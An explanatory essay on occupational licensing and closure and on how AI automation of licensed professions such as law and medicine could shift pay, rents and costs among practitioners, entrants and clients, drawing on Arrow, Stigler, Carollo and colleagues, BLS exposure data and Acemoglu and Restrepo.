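# Automation of licensed professional work: entry barriers, pay and who bears the costs

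## What licences, occupational closure and automation are

In most countries, the law reserves some occupations for people with a state licence. They include doctors, lawyers and pharmacists, but also electricians, estate agents and, in some places, florists. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now do part of the work in many of these occupations. When a machine takes over work that the law had reserved for licence holders, the licence affects who gains and who loses.

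American lawyers, for example, usually need seven years of full-time study after high school, according to *Lawyers*, a profile by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Most states then require candidates to pass a written bar exam and show a board that they are of good character. Lawyers research the law, draft contracts and wills, advise clients and argue before judges. The median lawyer earned $159,670 in BLS's May 2025 figures, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

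Suppose AI could do half of this work, such as most of the research and first drafts. A law firm's partners might charge the same fees and keep the saving, or competition might force them to charge clients less. Graduates who would have spent their first years on research and drafting might find no firm hiring. Someone halfway through law school might discover that the licence no longer repays the cost of the degree. Paralegals, who research and draft for lawyers and earn a median of $62,890 a year, could lose their jobs, or could take over some of the work that only lawyers do now, if the rules allowed it.

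### Licence, certification and registration

An occupational licence is permission that the state grants to a person to do a particular kind of work for pay, which is illegal without it. It usually depends on proof of competence, such as an exam. A lawyer's admission to the bar is one example. A business licence, by contrast, belongs to a firm. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes licensing from two milder kinds of regulation, certification and registration. Certification protects a job title but does not stop others from doing the work. In California, for example, anyone may plan the interior of an office for pay, but only people who have met set requirements may call themselves certified interior designers. Registration is compulsory but requires no particular qualification. Home-improvement contractors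 in Pennsylvania, for instance, must register with the state attorney general's office but do not have to pass a test of their skills.

In Carollo and colleagues' database of state and federal rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, licensing eventually replaced more than half of all certification and registration policies, which are milder forms of regulation. Legislatures seldom repealed licences. Because states set most American licensing rules, the same job can require a licence in one state but not in the next. Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026) singles out Louisiana's licence for florists, a well-known oddity.

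The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes licensing as reserving both a title and a set of activities for the licensed. The acts that the law allows members of an occupation to perform are their scope of practice. For example, a paralegal may draft a will for a lawyer to check, but in most of the United States may not independently advise the client about it. Scope of practice matters for automation because a rule that reserves an act for a licensed person may also stop a machine from performing it unsupervised.

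### Occupational closure

Licensing is only one way to keep competitors out of an occupation. Sociologists call all such methods occupational closure. In a research proposal from the late 1990s, Grusky and Weeden defined it as "the ability of an occupation to limit membership".

The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber observed that when many people compete for a livelihood, some of them use a trait that others have or lack (descent, religion, language, a diploma) as a reason to shut those others out. Which trait they choose hardly matters, since the aim is to reserve the opportunity for themselves. The British sociologist Frank Parkin developed the idea in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), distinguishing exclusion, by which a group secures its position at the expense of people below it, from usurpation, by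 which the people below try to win a share of what the group has. Parkin thought exclusion in modern economies works mainly through property and credentials. Some occupations practise both exclusion and usurpation. Nurses who campaign for the right to prescribe are trying to win a share of doctors' work, and the same nurses may resist giving nursing tasks to assistants with less training.

Kim Weeden, an American sociologist, made the theory measurable in a 2002 article on why some occupations pay more than others. She identified five devices of closure: licensing, educational credentials, voluntary certification, unions, and representation by an occupational association. In the summary by LIS (2023), a Luxembourg data centre for income research, members of an occupation can raise their pay by restricting the supply of labour, channelling demand towards themselves and signalling the quality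 of their service. A licence can do all three. A certificate mostly signals quality, because uncertified rivals can still do the work. An association that persuades insurers to pay only for its members' services channels demand without excluding anybody from the work.

Credentials are hard to judge because the same diploma can indicate quality to clients and restrict entry to the occupation. LSE's *College majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) makes this point about nurses and dietitians, whose qualifications give some indication of quality but also give incumbents, the people already practising, a means of controlling how many people join them. As an example of restricted entry in medicine, the economist Timothy Taylor, on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes figures by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that first-year places in traditional US medical schools rose by 34%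 between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50% and the population over 64 by 140%. There was no shortage of applicants, with 2.3 for every place in 2025.

Closure does not require written rules. *Class origin closure* (2026) uses three decades of British surveys to relate earnings to the share of an occupation's members whose parents held senior professional or managerial jobs. Informal barriers such as class origin do not keep out software. Neither does a protected title, since a client who accepts an uncertified adviser may also accept a chatbot. Of Weeden's five closure devices, only the licence can make it illegal to offer the substitute.

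### How many workers need a licence

Carollo and colleagues estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of the US workforce in 1950 and cover over 20% today. Most of the increase came from new laws. The rest, about a third according to OECD calculations, came from growth in service jobs that already required a licence, particularly in health care. Over the same decades, union membership fell from roughly a third of workers to about a tenth.

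Most recent estimates of the share of US workers who are licensed lie between 20% and 25%, though some are higher. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found 29% for 2008, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How does occupational licensing affect US consumers and workers* (2020) attributes the lower figure of 20% for 2012 to a change in methods and data sources.

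Estimates differ partly because they count different things. Carollo and colleagues count the jobs that state and federal laws cover, whether or not workers comply. The government's household survey instead counts people who report an active licence, also about 20%. Carollo and colleagues warn against treating the two figures as equivalent, because a law can cover a worker who never obtained the licence. The Minneapolis Fed's database of licensing laws also omits city laws, according to its article *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure*. Surveys differ in method too, and the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, suggests that online questionnaires may produce different answers from visits and telephone calls.

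People also misreport whether they have a licence. *Understanding the Data on Occupational Licensing*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, examines data in which 83% of white registered nurses reported having a licence, but only 72% of Hispanic and 70% of Black nurses did, although practically all working nurses must have one. Forgetful respondents and missing city licences both push the estimates down, so the true share is more likely to be somewhat above 20% than below it. The share also varies with education. In the 2008 data, according to the Minneapolis Fed, more than 44% of workers with postgraduate education needed a licence, compared with 15% of those who had not finished high school.

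Until recently, few researchers had measured how common licensing was outside North America and Europe. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) estimate licensing rates in 44 countries by combining existing surveys with new ones they ran between 2023 and 2026 in countries including Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa. The typical country licenses about 25% of its workers, and the share ranges from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. It is 28% in the United States, almost 33% in Germany and 40.2% in South Africa. Countries that license more tend to have lower income per head, weaker governance and more informal work, meaning work outside the tax and regulatory system. Hartley and Kleiner do not claim that licensing causes these conditions. Poor countries with weak institutions may adopt licences in the hope of raising quality, or some deeper feature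 of the state may produce both these conditions and more licensing.

The figures for poorer countries need caution because they rest on workers' own reports, the surveys concentrate on the formal sector, and enforcement varies. The sharpest criticism, from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concerns the workers whom Hartley and Kleiner leave out. They count workers as licensed if they hold a licence and say that their job requires one. They exclude people who say that their job requires a licence but do not have one, on the assumption that these people are confused. That is probably right in Germany, but in India such a person may be working illegally, and counting these workers would push the share of jobs that legally require a licence above 42.5%.

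Another correction would instead lower India's figure. Informal employment in India exceeds 70%. If the survey had reached only formal workers, and no informal worker held a licence, the 42.5% of formal workers with a licence would make up less than 13% of all Indian workers. That is an extreme case, but it shows that India's ranking is weak evidence. Comparisons among rich countries are more reliable. Taylor, who shares the doubts about India and Nigeria, notes that the United States licenses a larger share of its workers than Sweden, France, Italy or Britain, and a smaller share than Germany or Japan.

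### Rent, adjustment costs and incidence

Economists use the word rent for pay above what a worker could get in the next best job, after subtracting the cost of the required training. A lawyer might earn $160,000 a year when the next best occupation would pay $100,000. If repaying the years of study and the wages missed meanwhile takes $35,000 a year over a career, the rent is the remaining $25,000. *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom* (Bol and Weeden, 2013) attributes such rents to an artificial limit on the supply of labour in an occupation.

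Researchers cannot observe rent directly, but they can measure the licence premium, which is the pay difference between licensed workers and comparable unlicensed ones. Hartley and Kleiner put it at 6% to 19%. Part of the premium may only repay training or reflect skills that the data do not capture, so a 10% premium does not necessarily mean a 10% rent. The distinction matters for automation because a lawyer who loses $25,000 of rent still has no reason to regret the choice of career, while one who loses $50,000 has also lost part of what the training cost.

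Adjustment costs are what people lose while an economy adapts, through lower pay, unemployment, wasted training or missed careers. Some of these losses are not recorded in statistics. For example, a 19-year-old who gives up on law because the entry-level jobs have gone is not counted as unemployed or displaced.

Incidence is how a cost or gain is finally divided among workers, clients and owners, regardless of who first pays or receives it. An applicant for a licence pays for the course and the exam, but clients may repay some of that through higher fees. *The negative value of a job license*, from the Minneapolis Fed, reports research by Kleiner and Evan Soltas in which workers still bear most of the cost, chiefly as wages forgone while they qualify. If AI software saves a law firm ten hours on a contract, the incidence of the saving depends on whether rivals can undercut the firm's fee,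 and licensing limits who those rivals can be.

### Task automation and AI exposure

Task automation means that a machine takes over a task from a worker. A job consists of many tasks, so automating some of them can shrink the job, change it, or make the worker more productive at what remains. Automating tasks that require expertise, meaning knowledge that earns more because few workers have it, puts the worker's pay at risk. An expert whose routine tasks are automated may instead have more time for work that only an expert can do.

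AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. In August 2026 BLS published official exposure categories for every occupation in its employment projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the method, which combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical, and two of those rate tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time they take by at least half. The other two draw on records of actual use, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted each occupation's score in each source into a percentile rank, then took the median rank for the theoretical sources and the median for the two based on use. A clustering algorithm used these two medians to sort the 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

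The categories are based on ranks, so they show only how exposed occupations are relative to one another. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, the ranking would not change. The theoretical sources also assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, which today's systems far exceed. BLS cautions that the sources treat tasks as independent of one another and ignore bottlenecks. A rule that a licensed professional must approve the result is such a bottleneck, so an exposure category for lawyers reflects what software can do with legal text but not what the law allows it to do.

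BLS says that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages or an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI, and that it does not separate tasks AI takes over from tasks where AI helps the worker. For example, BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, though both are among the 206 occupations that TechInformed, a trade publication, counts in the very high category. BLS also expects employment in legal occupations as a whole to grow about as fast as the average. Survey indexes in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) suggest that AI use has spread widely across workplaces but is not yet deep.

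### Four views

People who accept these definitions disagree about what AI will do to licensed work. Some argue that licences protect clients, who cannot judge a professional's competence and are no better able to judge a machine's. Critics reply that licences protect incumbents from competition, and that the professions will use them against AI as they have against human rivals. Others expect automation to take away the extra pay that closure secured, even where the licence survives. The most hopeful expect AI to open expert work to people with less training, so that a paralegal or a nurse could do part of what now requires a lawyer or a doctor.

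## Two accounts of why professions are licensed

The disagreement over AI in the professions starts from an older one about why states license occupations. Under the public-protection account, licensing exists to protect clients, while under the restriction account, it exists to protect incumbents from competition. If a rule exists to protect clients from bad advice, there is a case for applying it to bad advice from software, but if it exists to protect fees, extending it to software costs clients money without benefiting them.

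### Clients who cannot judge what they buy

Patients cannot try out an operation before having it, and they may be unable to judge it afterwards, because people sometimes recover after poor treatment or die after good treatment. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), traced most of the peculiarities of medicine to this kind of uncertainty. Patients learn little from experience, since few have the same severe illness often enough to compare doctors, and doctors know far more than patients about what a treatment is likely to achieve. Arrow saw the same difficulty in most professional services, because clients are buying information and cannot tell what it is worth without already having it.

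George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how such ignorance can destroy a market, using second-hand cars as the example. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see a car's quality, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw and average quality falls too. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at only three-quarters of that price, so no cars are sold.

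Akerlof's argument about cars also applies to bookkeepers. Suppose clients would pay $60 an hour for a good bookkeeper and $20 for a bad one, and half are good. Clients who cannot tell them apart will offer about $40. If good bookkeepers can earn $50 in other jobs, they leave, and clients who would have paid $55 for competent work can find only bad ones. Akerlof counted this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated customers lose. A test that excluded the bad bookkeepers would bring the good ones back.

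In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality generally tends to deteriorate in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard, such as a licence, raises overall welfare in some cases. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. An occupation therefore cannot justify a licence just by showing that its clients know less than its practitioners. Leland also concluded that a profession allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high.

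Even a competent practitioner may cut corners once the client has signed, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, argued that required training reduces it, because well-trained people can do good work with less effort and so have less to gain from skimping. But clients who cannot see how much training someone has will not pay extra for it, so few people would choose long training if it were optional. Licensing requires it of everyone, so undertrained rivals cannot undercut those who did it. Shapiro found that this can raise the total benefit to clients and practitioners when clients cannot observe training, although clients who care a great deal about quality tend to gain at the expense of those who do not.

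Arrow thought that patients cope with their ignorance by trusting doctors and leaving decisions to them, and that doctors keep this trust by not behaving like ordinary salesmen. He thought strict entry requirements serve the same purpose, because they reduce patients' doubts about who is competent. Arrow found this explanation of licensing "much more tenable than any idea of a monopoly seeking to increase incomes". He conceded that established doctors no doubt welcomed the restriction, but argued that the public pressure needed to obtain it must have had deeper causes. In his view, how far the state should go depends on how hard clients find it to choose unaided and how serious the consequences of a mistake are. That test clearly justifies licensing surgeons but hardly justifies licensing barbers.

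By the same test, the public-protection account also has a strong case on AI. A client may not discover a mistake in a chatbot's contract until years later, in a dispute. A lawyer who drafts badly can lose the licence to practise, which software doesn't have. People who hold this account therefore conclude that a licensed person should answer for any professional advice that AI produces.

Arrow's own reasoning suggests some doubts about that conclusion. Patients learn little about a doctor because each sees only a few treatments, but a regulator could test one piece of software on thousands of cases before anyone relied on it. Testing every new lawyer that way would be impractical. Arrow also acknowledged that entry requirements guarantee past training, not continued good performance, so someone who passed the bar exam in 1990 may be a poor judge of a contract that AI drafted. And he criticised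 all-or-nothing medical licensing, under which expensive doctors spend time on tasks, such as immunisation, that need only a small fraction of their training. A rule that sends every routine AI answer to a licensed reviewer would repeat that waste.

### Keeping rivals out

Some of the early evidence for the restriction account came from doctors' pay. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, in a study of professional incomes before the Second World War, argued that restricted entry could explain why physicians earned more. Arrow, who reports the argument, considered their calculations tenuous because they rest on many assumptions. More recent figures are consistent with restricted entry. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes a comparison in which the United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people and the average OECD country has 3.8. Limits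 on entry to the profession could explain this gap, but so could giving more work to nurses.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry obtains regulation for itself and regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A politically powerful industry could ask for a subsidy instead, but newcomers would enter to claim a share of it. Control over entry keeps them out, so Stigler expected every occupation with enough political power to seek it. He also expected occupations to use the state against substitutes. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, for example, and building unions used building codes to oppose materials that saved labour.

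Stigler's most detailed case was a new technology, the truck. Around 1930 trucks began to take long-distance freight from the railways, and states responded by limiting how much a truck could carry. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler found that weight limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where more roads had a good surface. Together these three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A legislature that cared only about the public would also have kept heavy trucks off poor roads, but it would have had little reason to consider the length of rail journeys.

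Sincere reformers make such rules easier to pass. Economists call this a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, because both groups supported legal limits on alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the limits made their trade more profitable. In licensing, according to Conversable Economist, people who want to prevent harm to clients are on the same side as practitioners who want less competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further and later judged that it fits trucking and occupational licensing well but has trouble with environmental rules and other regulation that spread after 1970.

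The way licensing works day to day also supports this account. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended licensing board meetings for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Most board members belong to the profession they regulate. In an interview with Marketplace, *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth describes a case before Tennessee's board for alarm installers. A programmer had built AI facial-recognition software and was selling it to schools and hospitals that wanted to keep out known sex offenders. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require an installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, competitors caught up in the meantime, and by the programmer's account the decision effectively shut the business down. The same board also pursued someone who had put up a neighbour's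 security camera.

Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* reports that boards usually prosecute unlicensed practitioners more zealously than they discipline licensed ones, and that a licensed practitioner is more likely to get into trouble for breaking a rule against competition than for harming a client. A board that cared mainly about clients might be expected to concentrate on bad work by its own licensees. Jeffrey Miron's *Freeing Workers to Work* (2026), a statement of the restriction account from the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that the evidence shows that licences keep out low-quality providers. Allensworth, who is less sweeping, thinks boards are slow to accept new technology partly because their members know their own profession thoroughly but know little about the effects of regulation, so a board could delay useful software without any wish to protect fees.

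People who hold the restriction account expect professions to use licences against AI as the railways used weight limits against trucks. Allensworth says that when a chatbot drafts a contract, lawyers worry that the client may get bad advice and that cheap contracts will undercut their income. She expects the professions to resist, but also expects AI to force law boards to reconsider what counts as practising law, so that software may do much that now requires a lawyer. Medical boards resisted remote consultations for years, then relaxed their rules when the pandemic created overwhelming demand.

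Stigler's theory allows for such defeats. He noted that some occupations cannot effectively control their substitutes, as bus companies cannot stop neighbours from sharing a car. A person who asks a chatbot for a contract at home is much like those neighbours. Allensworth points out that a bar association can order an unlicensed person to stop drafting contracts, but that it is hard to say who wrote a contract that ChatGPT produced. Hospitals and law firms are easier to police than people at home, so a licence may be better at keeping AI out of institutions than at stopping clients from using it themselves.

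### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows who gains and who loses. Let annual pay be *w* thousand dollars. Clients want to hire (200 − *w*) thousand practitioners, and (*w* − 20) thousand people are willing to practise. The two numbers are equal when *w* is 110, so pay is $110,000 and 90,000 people practise.

The state now requires a licence that costs $20,000 a year, counting tuition and missed earnings spread over a career. That is closer to the cost of a law degree than to that of a typical licence. According to R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), the average US licence takes 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees, which would come to a few thousand dollars a year for a worker on median pay. Everyone now needs $20,000 more to make the occupation worthwhile, so supply falls to *w* − 40.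 Setting 200 − *w* equal to *w* − 40 gives pay of $120,000 and employment of 80,000.

A new entrant earns $120,000, spends $20,000 on the licence and keeps $100,000, compared with $110,000 before licensing. Entrants therefore bear half the cost, and clients bear the other half by paying more. The even split follows from the assumption that clients and workers respond equally strongly to pay. In American data, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) put the workers' share at 70%.

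People already in the occupation can do much better. Most licensing laws contain a grandfathering clause, which lets experienced practitioners skip some or all of the new requirements. Anyone whom the law exempts completely earns $120,000 instead of $110,000 and pays nothing, a gain of $10,000 a year. Suppose a professional association has 30,000 members, all exempt and all people who would have stayed in the occupation anyway. Together they gain $300m a year. Clients lose $850m, because they pay more and hire fewer people. The other 50,000 practitioners lose $500m, and the 10,000 people who no longer enter lose $50m. The association could still win the political argument if its members were the only people who had organised. (If the law exempted all 90,000 incumbents, pay would rise only gradually, as they retired.)

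A cap on numbers, by contrast, can block entry altogether. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats a licence as a cost of entry that becomes in effect infinite where the law fixes the number of places and holders cannot sell them, as with taxis in some cities. A cap of 80,000 would raise pay to $120,000 without requiring any training, so every holder would gain $10,000, but no one else could enter the profession.

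Now suppose AI can do one practitioner's work for a year (a practitioner-year) for $100,000. If the law bans this, pay stays at $120,000 and 80,000 people practise. If the law allows it, no client will pay a person more than $100,000, and at that price clients want 100,000 practitioner-years of work.

| | Pay ($000) | People practising (thousands) | Work done by AI (thousand practitioner-years) |
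|---|---|---|---|
| No licence, no AI | 110 | 90 | 0 |
| Licence, AI banned | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Licence, AI allowed, short run | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Licence, AI allowed, long run | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Clients save $20,000 on each of the 80,000 practitioner-years they were already buying, or $1,600m. They also buy another 20,000 practitioner-years and gain an average of $10,000 on each, or $200m. Their total gain is $1,800m a year.

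The 80,000 people who have already trained each lose $20,000 a year, or $1,600m in total. None of them leaves at first, because they cannot recover the cost of their training and $100,000 is still at least as much as they could earn elsewhere. Over time some retire, and young people deciding whether to replace them still have to pay for the licence. At $100,000 a year, supply is 100 − 40 = 60 thousand, so 20,000 places disappear. The 60,000 who remain each earn $20,000 a year less than they would under a ban, a loss of $1,200m. The people who would have filled the other 20,000 places lose only $10,000 each on average, or $200m, because they avoid the cost of the licence and earn something in another job. The total long-run loss is $1,400m a year.

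Allowing AI therefore produces a net gain of $200m a year at first and $400m later, which is small compared with the amounts transferred. A profession might still fight hard for a ban because each practitioner would lose $20,000 a year without one, while two million clients sharing the gain would get $900 each. The ban fits Stigler's argument that a regulated industry gains less from its privileges than the rest of the community loses, since in the short run it is worth $1,600m a year to practitioners and costs clients $1,800m.

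A rule that allowed AI only under a licensed reviewer would fall somewhere between a ban and free use, depending on the cost of review. If review added $20,000 or more to the cost of each practitioner-year, AI would no longer be cheaper than a person, and the rule would in effect be a ban.

The example leaves out quality, on which the public-protection account depends. If the training behind the licence improves the work so much that clients will pay $20,000 more for each practitioner-year, demand becomes 220 − *w*, pay rises to $130,000 and employment returns to 90,000. Entrants keep $110,000 after paying for the licence, as they did without it, and clients pay $20,000 more for work that is worth $20,000 more to them, so nobody loses. If clients valued the training at more than its cost, both they and the entrants would gain. The two accounts disagree about how the value of the training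 that real licences require compares with its cost.

Quality also affects the case for banning AI. Suppose using AI saved a client $20,000, but the work was worth $20,000 less to them than a professional's. Clients who could see the difference would gain nothing by switching, so a ban would be unnecessary for them. Clients who could not see it might switch and, in a bad case, lose much more than they saved. A ban protects only this second group, so the argument for it depends on how well clients can judge AI's work and on whether anyone else can judge it for them.

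The example also treats all clients alike and adds up their dollars, which hides who gains and who loses. In a 2022 draft of their study of licensing, Carollo and colleagues modelled clients who differ in how much they care about quality. In their model, if clients can judge quality, a licence only raises prices and makes them all worse off. If they cannot, a suitable licence can help those who care most about quality, while the others lose. Someone with a complicated estate may gain from a rule that only lawyers draft wills. Someone with one house and one child may end up paying for expertise that the will does not need, or die without a will.

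### The origins of American licences

In 1952 the Council of State Governments published a story, possibly invented, about a governor who asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted a licence to protect the public or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman replied, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each." Carollo and colleagues retell the story because it fits what they found in their database of American licensing laws from 1870 to 2020.

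In one model, a politician cares about both the public's welfare and political contributions. Members of an organised association count for more than other people because they contribute as well as being part of the public. The association wants a stricter licence than the public does whenever the training costs its members less than it costs the average worker, as it will if they are exempt. Yet the model predicts that risky work will attract more licensing even if the politician cares nothing for the public, because clients pay more for training they value, and practitioners therefore gain most from a licence that protects people. Evidence that states license dangerous work therefore supports the public-protection account without ruling out self-interest.

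There is strong evidence that states are more likely to regulate riskier occupations. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on the harm an error could do, the complexity of the work and direct contact with the public. They based the scores on written descriptions of tasks, partly because people in licensed jobs might exaggerate the risks of their own work. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on risk was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and 9 for contact with the public. Riskier occupations also tended to be regulated earlier. When states used milder rules than licensing, they mostly chose sensibly, with certification for work that is complex but not especially risky and registration for work that is risky but not complex.

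Some licences are hard to explain this way. All 48 states in the data license barbers and cosmetologists, whose work scores below average on both risk and complexity. Between 1900 and 1950 regulation spread to less and less risky occupations, until the newly regulated ones were no riskier than the typical job and somewhat less complex.

To measure the influence of practitioners, Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including law, medicine, nursing and accountancy. Because associations started in different years in different states, they could compare the same occupation in states with and without one. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points. They found no upward trend just before the founding, and no similar jump after the founding of national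 associations. State associations of civil engineers had no visible effect, but this is consistent with practitioners' influence, since the national society at first opposed licensing.

These results do not prove that the associations caused the laws, because people may have founded an association to campaign for a licence they already wanted. The nurses of Maryland reported in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the state nursing associations. The results still show that practitioners obtained the laws, as Stigler expected, but not whether the nurses mainly wanted to protect patients or to exclude rivals.

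The evidence on immigration bears more directly on exclusion. European workers who arrived in the United States between 1870 and 1940 tended to settle where people from their own country already lived and to take up similar jobs. Carollo and colleagues used these patterns to predict how many newcomers each occupation in each state would face, independently of conditions in that state. States were more likely to regulate the occupations that faced more competition. One additional predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the probability by 11%, and the effect was slightly larger for licences alone. An inflow of that size would double the workforce, so ordinary inflows would have had much smaller effects. But many early laws required practitioners to be US citizens, although citizenship has little to do with whether someone can do accounts. One historian of Wisconsin's 1913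 accountancy law described the citizenship rule as protection against British competitors.

Professional self-interest explains less about recent licensing laws. Before 1940, states licensed an occupation sooner if it had more practitioners. After 1980, the size of the occupation mattered less and party control mattered more. States under unified Democratic government were more likely to adopt new licensing rules, and those under unified Republican government were less likely. The federal government also in effect required states to license several occupations, including commercial drivers and nursing assistants. So a legislature today might restrict AI in a profession even if the profession's members had not campaigned for it.

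If incumbents respond to AI as they did to immigrants, they will seek tighter rules. A statute can't exclude software by citizenship or residence, so the rules would have to reserve particular tasks for people. Such rules could last a long time, since fewer than 5% of the policies in the database were permanently repealed, and legislatures voted directly to end only a fraction of those. Many of the other repealed policies, such as licences for horseshoers and watchmakers, ended only after the occupation had almost disappeared.

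## The view that automation takes away professionals' pay advantage

Even a licence that lasts for decades may not protect the pay that goes with it. Employers save most when a machine replaces expensive workers, so anything that raises pay above what workers could earn elsewhere also gives employers more reason to automate their work. On this view, restricting entry to a profession can encourage the automation it was meant to prevent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) develop this view most fully in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in May 2026. They list licensing requirements among the reasons some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, along with union contracts, bargaining and the higher wages some employers pay to discourage shirking.

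### How rents attract machines

In the model, the economy combines many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Workers belong to groups, such as women of a given age and education. Some of a group's tasks pay only a base wage, which any member can earn. Others pay more, and the excess is rent. Everyone in the group wants the better-paid jobs, but employers hire only as many people as are worth the higher wage. The last person hired in a high-rent job therefore adds more to output than they would in a base-wage job.

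Suppose a new technology can do some of these tasks. For each task, the employer compares the cost of the machine with the worker's full wage, including the rent, and chooses the cheaper way to get the same output. Even if inventors develop machines equally for high-rent and low-rent tasks, employers will use more of them for the high-rent tasks.

Suppose two jobs need the same skills, and workers in either could earn $50,000 a year elsewhere. One pays $50,000 and the other $70,000. A machine that can do either job costs $60,000 a year. The employer keeps the first worker, who is cheaper than the machine, and replaces the second, saving $10,000. The displaced worker takes a job at $50,000 and loses $20,000. Society now spends $60,000 on a machine to free labour that is worth $50,000 elsewhere, so it is $10,000 worse off.

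| Machine's cost ($000) | Jobs automated | Employers save ($000) | Workers lose ($000) | Net gain ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | The $70,000 job | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 45 | Both | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | Both | 110 | 20 | 90 |

The waste arises only when the machine costs between $50,000 and $70,000. A machine that costs less than $50,000 benefits society as a whole, but the better-paid worker still loses $20,000.

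Acemoglu and Restrepo derive an equation for the average pay of a whole group. In the simplest case, where displaced workers do not compete for other groups' tasks, it is

Δ*w* = Δ*y*/λ − δ/λ − ρδ

Here Δ*w* is the percentage change in the group's average pay, Δ*y* is the percentage change in the economy's output, and δ is the share of the group's work that machines take over. ρ is the percentage by which rents raised pay in the automated jobs above the group's average, and λ, set at 0.5, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Cheaper production raises pay by expanding output and with it the demand for everyone's work. Pay falls because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and it falls further because the jobs they lost paid better than the ones they find, an effect that models without rents leave out.

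Their central estimate of ρ is 35%. A group that loses 10% of its work to machines therefore loses 20% of its pay through crowding and another 3.5% through lost rents, before counting any benefit from higher output.

Rents also shrink the productivity gain from automation and can turn it into a loss. Acemoglu says in an MIT News article, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity" (Dizikes, 2026, *Study*). Suppose a machine cuts the cost of the automated work by a share π. For each dollar of labour it displaces, valued at the group's average pay, employers save (1 + ρ)π and workers lose ρ in rent, so the net gain is (1 + ρ)π − ρ. With ρ at 35% and π at 30%, employers save 40.5 cents and workers lose 35, which offsets about 86% of the savings. At that level of rent, productivity falls if the machine cuts costs by less than about 26%.

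### What happened between 1980 and 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and compared each group's pay in 1980 with its pay around 2016. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over, assuming that automation affected only routine jobs, defined as the most routine third of occupations. The estimate combined how heavily each group worked in such jobs in each of 49 industries with how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of each industry's income. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. When one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its pay fell by about 20% relative to the other's.

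Nobody records rents directly, so the researchers estimated them in two ways. The first used the spread of pay within each group. If the lowest-paid members earn no rent, automation should reduce their pay only through crowding, and any additional fall further up the scale would be lost rent. For every 10 percentage points of task loss, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of the scale and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile the fall was about as small as at the bottom, which fits the model if machines could not do some of the best-paid jobs. The researchers used the 30th percentile as the base wage and attributed about a fifth of the average fall in pay to lost rents.

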